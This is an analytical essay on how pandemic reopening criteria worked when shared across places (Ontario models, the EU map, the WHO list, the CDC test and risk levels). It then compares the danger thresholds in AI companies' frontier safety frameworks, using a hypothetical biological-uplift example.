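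Four three-week lockdowns ended local transmission in 90 percent of runs when countries synchronized them, and in 5 percent when they didn't. With four-week lockdowns, synchronized countries needed two rounds and unsynchronized countries needed four. When everyone locked down at once, cases fell so low that the last chains of infection could die out by chance. The exception was two three-week lockdowns, after which unsynchronized countries had fewer cases, but only because so many people had already caught the virus and become immune.

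These simulations leave out travellers from other continents, so Ruktanonchai and colleagues do not claim that Europe could really have eliminated the virus. They interpret the result as the chance of getting cases low enough for testing and contact tracing to cope. They also compare the synchronized runs to a case threshold for the whole region, although the simulated countries followed a fixed calendar regardless of case numbers. A shared threshold that each country applied to its own figures would not have the same effect, because Italy and Finland would cross it on different dates.

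A model of Ontario comes closer to testing different cut-offs. *Local lockdowns outperform global lockdown* (Karatayev, Anand and Bauch, 2020) simulated a year in which schools and workplaces closed across the province for 75 days, then opened or closed according to the number of confirmed cases. Either the whole province opened and closed together, or each county did so based on its own case count, with the same cut-off everywhere. At the best cut-off, the county-by-county approach required 22 percent fewer person-days of closure, with a similar number of infections. Rural counties could stay open when the virus had died out locally, even if Toronto had to close.

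The researchers then let the cut-off vary at random between counties, around an average of 15 cases per 100,000 people. More variation led to more infections and more days under closure. Infections spread from counties that reopened too soon to their neighbours, which then had to close again. Differences in how much counties tested also made both outcomes worse in most runs.

Because the average cut-off stayed the same, the extra infections and closures resulted from the differences between cut-offs. The size of the effect might differ elsewhere, especially in places more crowded than Ontario, but the finding suggests that governments can share a criterion without all reopening on the same day. The White House plan similarly let governors apply one list of criteria county by county, but it gave them no cut-off for cases.

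### What followed reopening

Studies of the actual reopenings mostly estimate the effect of lifting restrictions, regardless of what neighbouring places were doing. They are therefore better evidence about the effects of lax criteria than about the effects of criteria that differ from place to place.

In *US Trends in COVID-19–Associated Hospitalization and Mortality Rates*, Gupta, Georgiou and colleagues (2021) compared trends in hospitalizations and deaths before and after reopening in 47 states, using data from 16 April to 31 July 2020. They left out the first 12 days after reopening to allow for the time between infection and hospital admission. The daily change in the number of people in hospital was 1.6 per 100,000 residents higher after reopening than before. Four weeks after reopening, the estimated increase was about 27 per 100,000, with a margin of error from 8 to 45. The change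 in the trend for deaths was not statistically significant.

That estimate depends heavily on statistical adjustment. The raw average was 26 patients per 100,000 before reopening and 13 after, probably because the spring wave was ending. Oddly, hospital numbers in the study rose more in states that reopened in phases than in states that reopened everything at once. Caution is unlikely to have made things worse. The phased states had about twice as many people in hospital when they reopened, so they may have been cautious because their epidemics were more severe. Gupta and colleagues therefore describe their results as associations and do not claim that reopening caused the rise.

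*Association of State-Issued Mask Mandates and Allowing On-Premises Restaurant Dining* (Guy, Lee and colleagues, 2021), a CDC study, examined 3,076 counties where states had allowed restaurants to resume on-premises dining. It found no significant change in the growth of cases for the first 40 days. From then until day 100, the daily growth rate was about one percentage point higher than just before reopening. The growth rate for deaths was 2.2 points higher after 61 to 80 days and 3.0 points higher after 81 to 100.

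The delay may have arisen because many restaurants opened late or because customers took time to return. If the delay is real, it exposes a weakness in the federal plan. A state could move from one phase to the next after 14 days without a rebound, but the effect of opening its restaurants might not have appeared for another month. Even a governor who followed the criteria exactly could have completed all three phases before the effect appeared in the case figures. However, case growth had also been higher 41 to 60 days before restaurants reopened, so these counties' epidemics were already changing for other reasons, which makes the delayed effect less certain.

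Some states would not let their cities keep indoor dining closed. *The Impact of Keeping Indoor Dining Closed on COVID-19 Rates* (Schnake-Mahl, O'Leary and colleagues, 2022) used this as a natural experiment, comparing 11 large cities between March and October 2020. New cases were 61 percent lower over six weeks in cities that kept indoor dining closed than in cities that reopened it, according to a summary by Drexel University (2021). The sample is small, and the cities differed in other ways too. But the cities that had to reopen were under a common state rule that they could not make stricter, whereas a common floor would have let them do so.

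Estimates of deaths are even weaker. *Influence of state reopening policies in COVID-19 mortality* (Tam, Walker and Moreno, 2022) projected how many people would have died by the end of August in the 12 states with the most deaths if the restrictions of late April had stayed in place. Texas had 6.4 times as many deaths as projected, Arizona 5.3 times and Florida 5.2 times. Earlier reopening correlated with more excess deaths, but the date of a state's mask mandate correlated more strongly. Massachusetts had also loosened its restrictions, yet it had only half as many deaths as projected, so the projections could be wrong by a factor of two.

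*Does high COVID-19 spread impact neighbouring countries?* estimates that weaker control in Northern Ireland caused between 7,186 and 9,611 cases in the five border counties of the Republic of Ireland during the first year of the pandemic. That was 26 to 35 percent of all cases in those counties, but only 3 to 4 percent of the Republic's total. The two governments also imposed and eased lockdowns on separate schedules, which probably caused some of the cases attributed to weaker control.

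### When officials ignored the criteria

Nobody seems to have measured how much harm governors did by ignoring their criteria. The obvious method is to compare states that had met the federal benchmarks when they reopened with states that had not, but trackers at the time gave conflicting lists of which states had met them.

In *Relationship among state reopening policies, health outcomes and economic recovery*, Ligo, Mahoney and colleagues (2021) matched the rules in 37 states to the White House phases. They found that some states reopened when infections were low or steadily falling, but others reopened near their highest infection rates to date, which no reasonable reading of a "downward trajectory" allows. The study's causal estimates are for consumer spending, so they do not show how many infections followed.

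A common criterion would not have solved this problem, because the states already had one. The benefits in the Ontario model also depend on every county closing as soon as its cases pass the cut-off, as Karatayev and colleagues assumed. They warned that hesitation could let cases surge. If half the counties ignored a common cut-off, the province could easily do worse than if each county kept to its own.

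### How much could any official criterion matter?

Most people had stayed at home by choice, which is the strongest evidence against blaming reopening criteria. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) used phone data to count customers at 2.25 million American businesses. Visits fell by 60 percentage points, and Goolsbee and Syverson attribute only 7 of those points to legal orders.

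They reached that number by comparing businesses on either side of a policy border within the same local economy. In the Quad Cities, for example, Moline and Rock Island in Illinois were under a stay-at-home order, while Davenport and Bettendorf in neighbouring Iowa were not. Customer visits fell on both sides, and the fall was only about a tenth larger on the side with the order. Visits had begun to drop before most orders took effect. They fell further where more local people had died, and people avoided busy shops more than quiet ones, as one would expect if they feared infection.

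Lifting the orders had a similarly small effect. Visits fell by about 8 percent when governments imposed orders and rose by about 5 percent when they repealed them. In an update covering the main reopening period, from 18 May to 16 August, Goolsbee and Syverson estimated the rebound at 7.7 percent. New restrictions that autumn reduced visits by 8.9 percent. Even a perfect criterion for lifting orders would therefore have directly changed only a small share of people's activity.

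Goolsbee and Syverson also found no sign that shoppers crossed borders to escape restrictions, since the average distance customers travelled did not rise. Holtz and colleagues did find extra travel, but only about half a percent, which a study of shopping distances could easily miss.

The spillovers through friends and neighbours are a more serious problem for the border comparison. If an order in Illinois also persuaded people in Davenport to stay at home, visits would fall on both sides of the river, and the comparison would count the fall in Davenport as voluntary. *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19* points out that people may also take an order as a sign of how bad the outbreak is, so some of the fear that Goolsbee and Syverson measured could have come from government policy. The 7 points probably understate the combined effect of all the orders,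 though it is hard to say by how much.

Ligo and colleagues found a larger economic effect. In five states that reopened between 20 and 27 April, credit and debit card spending recovered 15 percent more than in 21 states that did not reopen that week. But those 21 states included New York, New Jersey and Massachusetts, where the epidemic had been especially deadly and people had more reason to stay at home. Goolsbee and Syverson's comparison of neighbouring towns controls for that difference better.

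Visits to shops are also a poor measure of infections. The orders moved customers from restaurants and bars to grocery shops. That shift would barely change total visits but could reduce infections considerably, because people take off their masks to eat and drink. So an order that cut visits by 7 points could have cut infections by proportionally more.

Syverson still sees a sound economic case for restricting contact more than people would choose to on their own. In an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where he teaches, he argues that people take precautions only until the inconvenience outweighs the benefit to themselves, and do not fully count the harm of passing the virus to others. The states in the model by Holtz and colleagues make the same mistake when they ignore how their restrictions benefit their neighbours.

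## Did shared pandemic criteria work better?

Common criteria are the obvious remedy if governments overlook how their restrictions help their neighbours. The World Health Organization (WHO) offered a list to every government in April 2020, and the 27 countries of the European Union agreed on a more detailed set that October. The United States relied on a single test in the first weeks of its epidemic and, later, on a single national measure of local risk. None of these was a clean experiment, because nobody knows how the same places would have fared otherwise. But governments shared different parts of the criterion in each case, so comparing the cases can show which parts caused trouble.

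### Europe's common map

In the Council of the EU's *Council Recommendation (EU) 2020/1475* (2020), national governments agreed on common criteria for restricting travel between their countries, though each still decided when to open and close its own shops and schools. The criteria used three indicators: new cases per 100,000 people over 14 days, the weekly share of tests that were positive, and weekly tests per 100,000 people. Every country would send its figures each week to the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), an EU agency, which would colour each region on a public map.

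| Colour | New cases per 100,000 people in 14 days | Test positivity |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Under 25 | Under 4 percent |
| Orange | Under 50 | 4 percent or more |
| Orange | 25 to 150 | Under 4 percent |
| Red | 50 to 150 | 4 percent or more |
| Red | Over 150 but under 500 | Any |
| Dark red | 500 or more | Any |

Governments added dark red in February 2021. A region turned grey if it reported too little data or carried out 300 or fewer tests per 100,000 people in a week.

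This design avoided two weaknesses of the American criteria. A region with 100 cases per 100,000 was orange if 2 percent of its tests were positive and red if 6 percent were, so a region that found its cases by testing widely got a milder colour than one that was probably missing many. A region also couldn't turn green by giving up testing, because it would turn grey instead. But the criteria only partly corrected for differences in testing. Above 150 cases per 100,000, positivity no longer affected the colour. The Council also accepted national figures for testing and positivity until regional ones became available, so a badly hit region in a country with low overall positivity could look safer than it was.

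The governments shared much less of the response. They agreed not to restrict travellers from green regions. For travellers from other regions, each country could require a test, a quarantine, both or neither, though it should not normally refuse entry. From February 2021, countries were supposed to require both a test and a quarantine for travellers from dark red regions. All of this was advice, since the Council of the EU acknowledged that health policy is a national responsibility.

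The European Court of Auditors later examined how far governments had complied. In May 2021, twelve countries were still not reporting regional data every week. In June, the European Commission asked governments whether they were using the common map and thresholds, and eight did not answer, including Italy, the Netherlands and Poland. Those eight may still have been using the map, but the auditors also found that entry rules for travellers with no vaccination or past infection ranged from quite open to quite restrictive on 21 June 2021. They called the result a "patchwork of individual measures".

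Even the figures on the map were not fully comparable, because countries had different testing strategies. The same formula could give different colours to two countries with similar epidemics, and the ECDC had no power to inspect their data or collect its own.

The auditors also found that travellers could avoid controls that covered only some borders. In February 2021 Germany introduced checks on its border with Czechia to keep out new variants, but not on its border with Poland. Travellers from Czechia could still enter Germany through Poland, because nobody was checking the Czech-Polish border either.

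The Commission could do little about this, because its only legal tool against a travel restriction was an infringement procedure, which often takes several years and becomes inadmissible once the breach has ended. Most restrictions would have ended long before a court ruled on them.

The audit assessed coordination, not infections, so it doesn't show whether the map slowed the virus. But the map gave outsiders a way to spot governments that treated similar regions differently, which the Council had told governments not to do. This was useful, though less so than common rules would have been.

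### One list, many readings

The WHO's list was much broader. The day before the White House published its own criteria, Michigan Public (2020) reported that the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, had said governments must meet six conditions before lifting restrictions. The WHO set no numerical cut-offs. Under its condition on transmission, a country should have only sporadic cases and clusters with known sources, or "at a minimum" a number of cases that its health system could manage. In a country with many hospital beds, the second standard could allow thousands more cases than the first.

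Governments interpreted the WHO's conditions for leaving lockdown differently. Cresswell, Dhami and Sheikh compared national plans with those conditions. Most plans aimed to bring the transmission rate below 1, but Singapore wanted daily infections in single digits or even at zero. Many countries, particularly rich ones, paid too little attention to the conditions on care homes, workplaces and public involvement.

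In *Lockdown rollback checklist* (2020), Hale, Phillips and colleagues at the University of Oxford tried to turn the WHO's six conditions into scores. They had data for four of them.

| WHO condition | Oxford's measure |
|---|---|
| Transmission is under control | Fewer than 50 new cases a day, and slower growth than a week earlier |
| The health system can find and isolate all cases | Policies on testing and contact tracing, scored from 0 to 5 |
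| Vulnerable settings face little risk of outbreaks | None |
| Workplaces have preventive measures | None |
| The country manages the risk of importing and exporting cases | Limits on international travel, scored from 0 to 3 |
| Communities understand and take part | A national information campaign, and less movement than before the epidemic |

On 22 April 2020, no country fully met all four criteria, and fewer than a dozen came close. Hale and colleagues warned that the checklist was better at identifying countries that were not ready than countries that were, and that it scored the policies governments announced, not how well they carried them out.

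The scores also show how much a common list depends on who chooses the indicators. The same limit of 50 cases a day applied to both Iceland and India, which has nearly 4,000 times as many people. In the published table, Vietnam ranked first and Iran last, and Italy ranked well above Taiwan, although Italy was reporting thousands of new cases a day and Taiwan only a handful. This was probably because the checklist counted reduced movement as a sign of public participation. Taiwan had never locked down, so its people had less reason to stay at home.

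The Oxford team soon revised its method so heavily that it renamed the checklist the *Risk of Openness Index*. The Blavatnik School of Government (2020), where the team worked, cautioned that the index did not measure which countries were "safe" or "unsafe". Governments had a common list of aims, but each still needed its own indicators and cut-offs before it could use the list to decide when to reopen.

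### One test for the whole country

Sharing an indicator can also go wrong if everyone depends on the same instrument to measure it. In January 2020 the CDC began developing a test for the new coronavirus, and in February it sent kits to public health laboratories around the United States. Each laboratory had to verify that its kit gave the right results on known samples before using it on patients. Within days, some laboratories reported that their kits had failed this check.

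Until those laboratories could verify the kit, only the CDC's own laboratory could test patients in the country, according to *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at HHS, the CDC's parent department. The CDC released a working kit in late February. Dark Daily (2024), a laboratory trade publication, said the delay came at "a critical juncture". It is hard to say how many infections the delay allowed, but officials could not count cases that went untested.

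The auditors traced the failure to a small research group under great pressure. The lead laboratory normally had two or three scientists and had no written procedures for making test kits. Its lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part-time. The group had no samples of the virus, so it needed synthetic viral material to verify the kit. Outside manufacturers could not start for at least two weeks, so the CDC laboratory that was already making the kit's chemicals made the viral material too. That laboratory normally kept the two jobs apart, because a trace of viral material in the chemicals can make a clean sample test positive. It took precautions, but the CDC could not later rule out contamination.

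The CDC sent out kits before it had finished its quality checks. According to KQED's *CDC Report*, an internal review obtained by NPR found that laboratory officials knew the kit had a high failure rate and sent it anyway.

Other tests existed, but American laboratories could not simply switch to them. The WHO was distributing its own kit, developed by its partners at the same time as the CDC's. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that this timing and American rules on approving tests both contributed to the CDC's decision to use its own test. Other laboratories could design tests, but in a declared emergency they needed authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before using them on patients. The FDA relaxed this rule only at the end of February. The CDC needed updated authorization even for its corrected kit.

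Some central checking was reasonable, since a bad test from a private laboratory could also have misled doctors. The CDC produced a working kit within two months of China publishing the virus's genome, faster than it had produced tests in earlier epidemics. But the damage came from relying on one supplier while restricting substitutes, so one laboratory's mistake disrupted testing across the country. Laboratories could have used different kits and still shared a definition of a confirmed case. Several tests checked against the same reference samples would have given comparable counts, and if one had failed, the others could have stayed in use.

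### A new measure overnight

Two years later, the CDC had plenty of tests. Since July 2021 it had rated each county by new cases per 100,000 people and by test positivity, using the worse rating when the two differed, according to its *Guidance for Implementing COVID-19 Prevention Strategies*. It advised people in counties rated "substantial" or "high" to wear masks indoors. A hundred new cases per 100,000 people in a week, or 10 percent positivity, was enough for a "high" rating.

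On 25 February 2022 the CDC replaced these ratings with COVID-19 Community Levels, which relied mainly on hospital data. The worse of two measures, new hospital admissions and the share of beds occupied by COVID-19 patients, set a county's level. The cutoffs depended on whether the county had fewer than 200 new cases per 100,000 people in a week. Below that rate, a county reached the high level at 20 admissions per 100,000 or 15 percent of beds. Otherwise, it reached the high level at 10 admissions per 100,000 or 10 percent of beds.

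That morning, 95 percent of counties were under advice to wear masks. By evening, Kaplan (2022) reported in *Coronavirus Today*, masks were optional in 63 percent of counties, home to 72 percent of Americans. More than half of counties had changed risk category in a day with no change in their epidemics. A county with 150 cases and 5 admissions per 100,000 people, and with COVID-19 patients in 4 percent of its beds, would have been rated high risk under the old measure and low risk under the new one.

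Infections were also falling quickly as the Omicron wave receded. In its briefing, the CDC (2022) said that only about a third of counties would have been at the low or medium level a week earlier. The size of the overnight drop therefore depended partly on when the CDC switched.

The CDC had good reasons for the change. Vaccination and past infection had made the average case milder, and case counts had become less reliable because people who tested at home rarely reported the result. But the CDC also changed the hazard it was measuring, from a person's risk of meeting someone infectious to the risk that hospitals could not cope. John Woolfolk of the San Jose Mercury News told the CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, that his readers mostly wanted to know how to avoid catching the virus. She answered that anyone could look up local transmission and wear a mask if they preferred.

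The change also affected local rules that relied on the CDC's measure. Los Angeles County had tied its mask mandate to the old recommendations. The county was still at the high level that evening, though figures on the CDC's website suggested it might already qualify for medium. The county's health director said she was in no rush, and Kaplan expected a new plan to take at least another week.

Critics also objected that a measure based on hospitals gives warning too late. People reach hospital some time after they catch the virus, and new restrictions take about three weeks to affect severe illness. Walensky said that the new measure could predict weeks ahead when the CDC tested it on earlier waves. In *Adaptive metrics for an evolving pandemic*, Bilinski, Salomon and Hatfield (2023) examined how well such measures predicted deaths three weeks later. Hospital admissions alone often did as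 well as admissions combined with cases and occupied beds, so the CDC had lost little ability to predict deaths by moving away from case counts. But deaths come late in a wave, and Bilinski and colleagues compared measures that predict them to a "fire alarm", which goes off once a surge has already begun.

They also found that no fixed cut-off stayed reliable. A cut-off of 5 weekly admissions per 100,000 people predicted high state mortality with more than 90 percent accuracy in three of the quarters they studied. In mid-2022 its accuracy fell below 50 percent, because the same number of admissions now led to fewer deaths. They also tried recalculating the cut-off every week from the most recent data, which was about 12 percentage points more accurate than the Community Levels for states and 6 points for counties. A cut-off that changes every week is harder for the public to follow, but the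 method for changing it can be public and fixed in advance, unlike a sudden change of measure.

The new levels were also unstable. *Evaluation of the United States definitions for COVID-19 community risk levels* (Mokhtar, Parpia and colleagues, 2022) applied them to two years of past data and found that about a quarter of counties changed level from one week to the next. Only 30 percent of medium-level counties stayed at that level for three weeks. Part of the instability came from hospital counts below four, which the government hid and the researchers had to fill in. When they left those hospitals out, low- and high-level counties became much steadier, but medium-level ones barely improved.

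By the summer, the Stat News opinion article *Community-level risk* (2022) was calling the levels "uninformative". In 2023 the CDC replaced them with a simpler measure based only on hospital admissions.

### Why places might need different cut-offs

The levels were least stable in rural and low-population counties, where a handful of patients can change the rate. If a hospital's catchment area has 10,000 people, two admissions in a week produce a rate of 20 per 100,000, which is enough for the highest level. Mokhtar and colleagues suggested that such counties might need their own cut-offs.

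Places can also differ in how much they lose from each kind of mistake. Bilinski and colleagues built this into their method with a weight, *w*. It is the net benefit of acting when a surge is coming, divided by the cost of acting when none is. Suppose the chance of a surge is *p*, and count the cost of needless action as 1. Holding back then risks an expected loss of *wp*, while acting risks an expected loss of 1 − *p*. Acting is better when *wp* is larger than 1 − *p*, which means when

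*p* > 1/(1 + *w*)

Two officials can use the same indicator and forecast but act at different thresholds without either making an error. An official who considers a missed surge twice as bad as a false alarm should act once the chance of a surge passes one in three, while one who considers a false alarm twice as bad as a missed surge should wait until it passes two in three.

Hospital capacity is one reason for the weight to differ, since a missed surge does more harm where few beds are spare. New York's regional rules accounted for this by requiring each region to have 30 percent of its own beds free. Similarly, *Utilizing disease transmission and response capacities to optimize covid-19 control in Malaysia* combined measures of the country's capacity to respond with four levels of transmission, whose cut-offs were derived from Malaysian data.

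Prevalence matters too, especially for travel. Visitors from a region with 100 cases per 100,000 people could start outbreaks in a place with almost none, but would add little to the epidemic in a place with 400. The European map coloured only the region people came from, so the Council asked each government to consider conditions in its own territory too. Two countries could reasonably treat the same red region differently. William Schaffner, an infectious-disease specialist at Vanderbilt University, welcomed the CDC's new levels because they let places recover at different speeds, though he told the Los Angeles Times it would be "very hard" to bring precautions back.

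### What officials could learn from the differences

Variation in rules is also useful because it provides evidence of their effects. Goolsbee and Syverson could compare neighbouring towns only because the towns were in states with different rules. If every state had closed and reopened its restaurants on the same day, the effect of the policy would have been much harder to separate from the effects of the season or public fear.

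Much of this evidence was hard to use because states and countries recorded cases, hospital admissions and deaths in different ways. RAND warned that these differences could undermine comparisons between them. The cautious states were also often the hardest hit, which could make caution look harmful.

Several studies of the 2020 reopenings also came too late to inform the governors' decisions, appearing in 2021 or 2022. By then vaccines and new variants had changed the relationship between cases, hospital admissions and deaths, so even a correct lesson about a cut-off could be out of date.

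Some of the most useful comparisons didn't use the official figures. Goolsbee and Syverson measured shop visits with phone data collected in the same way on both sides of each border, where policies differed, and they had results within months. We learn much less from local experiments when each place also measures the results in its own way.

### Sharing the parts separately

The case for shared criteria is therefore strongest for a common indicator, because it makes places comparable without forcing them to act alike. Besides using the same formula, places must test similar groups of people, and someone needs the power to check what they report, which the ECDC lacked. Places should also have more than one kind of test kit, so that a faulty one does not leave everyone unable to measure.

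The evidence on common cut-offs is more mixed. Varied cut-offs made matters worse in the Ontario model, but the model varied them at random, so the result doesn't necessarily count against cut-offs chosen to suit local conditions. Differences that reflect hospital capacity or small populations are easier to defend than arbitrary ones. Even a well-chosen cut-off needs a plan for changing it. European governments revised their criteria twice in the first nine months, and the CDC kept one measure until it no longer suited the epidemic, then replaced it in a day.

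Governments shared responses least, so there is little evidence on whether identical responses would have worked. Germany's open border with Poland shows that they matter most where people can go round a strict control, which then achieves little. Elsewhere, countries were better at agreeing on evidence than on how to respond to it. In a second audit, reported in The Brussels Times' *EU auditors*, the European Court of Auditors found that only one of four digital tools for easing travel had worked. That tool, the EU Digital COVID Certificate, was a standard proof of vaccination, testing or recovery that border officials in any member country could read.

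## How do the companies' danger thresholds differ?

Each AI company decides which dangers need a threshold and how to describe it, with no equivalent of Europe's common map. Most revise their wording often. Of the twelve frameworks METR compared in December 2025, all but those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had capability thresholds.

Five of the largest developers have published newer documents than the ones METR compared. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced an older framework on 7 April. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) dates from February.

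OpenAI has two documents in force. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach, which OpenAI (2026) still describes as the foundation of its work on severe risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and European law. The biological thresholds have the same wording in both documents, but the levels are called High and Critical in the *Preparedness Framework* and Tier 2 and Tier 3 in the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

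METR's descriptions of Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA date from December 2025. Its list includes no Chinese developer.

### Which dangers have thresholds?

| Company | As of | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research | Manipulation | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Named, no threshold | Yes, mostly provisional |
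| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, provisional | Yes, at a lower level |
| Meta | April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Under loss of control | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Under "advanced autonomy" | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| xAI | December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| NVIDIA | December 2025 | Named, no threshold | Named, no threshold | Not listed | Named, no threshold | Not listed |

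Biological and chemical weapons are the only danger that all eight companies name. All except Anthropic also name cyberattacks. METR listed cyber operations among the threats covered by version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but the current version has no threshold for them, so hacking skill alone would not cross a threshold. Anthropic says that the policy concentrates on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that separate documents deal with legal requirements such as SB 53, so the policy is not a full list of the dangers Anthropic monitors.

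The companies disagree most about manipulation. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. A year later, OpenAI added manipulation back in the document it wrote to meet its legal obligations, but set no tiers for it. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may be a better defence against influence operations than testing beforehand. That is reasonable, since the success of a propaganda campaign depends on its audience and reach, which are hard to reproduce in a test. But the document is supposed to satisfy the European Union's Code of Practice, which calls for measurable tiers for each systemic risk a company identifies.

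Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation, which it calls exploratory. A model crosses the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm could reasonably follow. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) covered only weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. The company added thresholds for manipulation and loss of control in 2026.

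Meta has no manipulation threshold, probably because of how it chooses which dangers to include. An outcome must be plausible, catastrophic and impossible to achieve today without general-purpose AI, and its effects must be either immediate or irreversible. A campaign that slowly changed public opinion could easily fail the last requirement, and Meta leaves gradual harms to its other safety processes. It does count large-scale scams as a cyber risk.

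The companies also differ on nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic's thresholds covered them in version 2.2 of its policy but now cover only chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind still covers all four kinds. OpenAI names all four as risks, but its higher tiers describe only biological and chemical threats, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Meta thinks access to materials limits a would-be nuclear attacker more than access to expert knowledge does.

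### The biological threshold in parts

Six of the companies have published a threshold for AI models that help people with little expertise make weapons. The table's wording for Microsoft and Amazon dates from 2025.

| Company | Whose ability | How much help | Compared with | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | "Significantly help" them make or obtain a known kind of weapon and deploy it | Not stated | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
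| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, for the framework as a whole |
| Google DeepMind | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Enough to add expected harm | A world without generative AI | "Severe", with no figure |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | "Substantially contribute" to their success at complex chemical or biological work | Two different baselines | "Medium-impact" weapons |
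| Microsoft | People with moderate skill, such as a science education | "Meaningful uplift" in developing and delivering a known weapon | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amazon | People who are not experts in the subject | "Material uplift" that lets them reliably produce and deploy a weapon | Other publicly available research or tools | Not stated |

None of the six companies puts a number on how much help is too much. OpenAI says its tier system "quantifies" what a model can do, but it defines the tiers in words. According to METR, xAI relies much more on numerical benchmarks, though xAI says only that it "may utilize" its thresholds.

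Meta uses two baselines that could lead to opposite conclusions. When deciding whether to include an outcome in its framework, Meta asks whether anyone could achieve it with existing tools but without general-purpose AI. For studies of uplift, however, it defines the comparison group as people with textbooks, the internet and existing AI models.

OpenAI's figure for harm is close to the one in SB 53. Anthropic deliberately avoids such legal definitions and uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. A plot that might kill a hundred people would clearly meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm but probably not Anthropic's.

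Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft also have thresholds for new kinds of weapon. To reach Anthropic's, a model must be able to replace one of the perhaps hundreds of world-leading specialists whom a weapons team would otherwise have to recruit. The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and the weapon must be able to cause consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. In version 2.2, Anthropic's higher threshold instead concerned weapons programmes run by states with moderate resources.

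Meta's threshold for new biological weapons requires less than Anthropic's. A model crosses it if it would substantially contribute to a well-resourced group's ability to "meaningfully accelerate" development of an agent with significant new capabilities. If a model halved the time such a group needed, but the group still had to recruit a leading specialist, the model could cross Meta's threshold without crossing Anthropic's. OpenAI's top tier also includes a model that, once connected to laboratory equipment, could carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention, even if the threat were already known.

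Google DeepMind has instead added a level below its main threshold to track models that could create a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes the new levels but criticises the framework's continued reliance on internal judgment. Google DeepMind may catch problems earlier with the new level, but it gives no figure for "significant" either.

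### One model under five wordings

A hypothetical model shows how much the wording matters. Suppose researchers give people a harmless laboratory task that requires many of the same skills as making a known biological weapon, and record how many succeed with different tools.

| Group | Tools of 2021 | Today's public tools, including AI | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a science degree but no relevant expertise | 5 percent | 18 percent | 20 percent |
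| Trained biologists | 40 percent | 45 percent | 70 percent |

Suppose also that the model cannot help anyone design a new kind of weapon, and that all five companies accept these results as good evidence about real weapons. In practice, each company runs its own tests, so they would probably have different evidence.

| Company | Results that count | Has the model crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Non-experts, from 5 to 20 percent | Probably |
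| Amazon, 2025 wording | Non-experts, from 18 to 20 percent | No |
| Anthropic | Non-experts, from either 5 or 18 to 20 percent | Depends on the baseline |
| Meta | Non-experts, from 18 to 20 percent, and biologists, from 45 to 70 percent | Probably, because of the biologists |
| Google DeepMind | Either group, if it has limited resources, compared with no generative AI | Depends on the meaning of "severe" |

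OpenAI's wording compares the model with the tools of 2021, and the model makes novices four times as likely to succeed as those tools did. That sounds like meaningful assistance, although someone could argue that a 20 percent success rate does not "enable" most of them to do anything. Amazon's wording compares the model with other publicly available tools. A gain of two percentage points over those is hardly material, and novices who fail four times out of five are not working reliably.

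It is unclear what baseline Anthropic uses for known weapons, because its current policy doesn't state one. The October 2024 version compared what attackers could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources available in 2023, assuming they had funding and up to a year to work. The current version refers to 2023 only in its threshold for new weapons.

Non-experts gain almost nothing from the model over existing tools, but Meta has a separate scenario in which a well-resourced group of highly skilled people produces a high-impact weapon of a known kind. The biologists' gain of 25 points would probably count as a substantial contribution to that scenario. At OpenAI, the same gain might only put the model in the lowest tier, which includes models that lower barriers for experts. Under Microsoft's 2025 wording, "some assistance" to an expert working on a known weapon falls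 at the medium level.

Whether a model crosses Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm, which is the chance of an attack succeeding multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose one poorly funded group attempts an attack that would kill 1,000 people if it succeeded, and the model raises the chance of success by 15 percentage points. The added expected harm is 0.15 × 1,000, or 150 deaths. If ten such groups each attempted an attack, it would be 1,500. Google DeepMind does not define the boundary between "significant" and "severe" harm, so either figure could fall in either category. It also publishes no estimate of how many groups are likely to try.

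### How much do the companies agree?

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) examined the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2025 and found "slight variations on the same core" threshold. Each company was concerned with whether a model could significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The Forum calls this "non-expert uplift" and describes an emerging consensus around it.

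The Forum is right that some of the differences are only in phrasing. A "novice" with a basic technical background and a "non-subject matter expert" describe much the same person. Testers also learn little from "significant", "meaningful" and "material" without further definition. Even the baselines of OpenAI and Google DeepMind are closer than they sound, because few people used generative AI in 2021.

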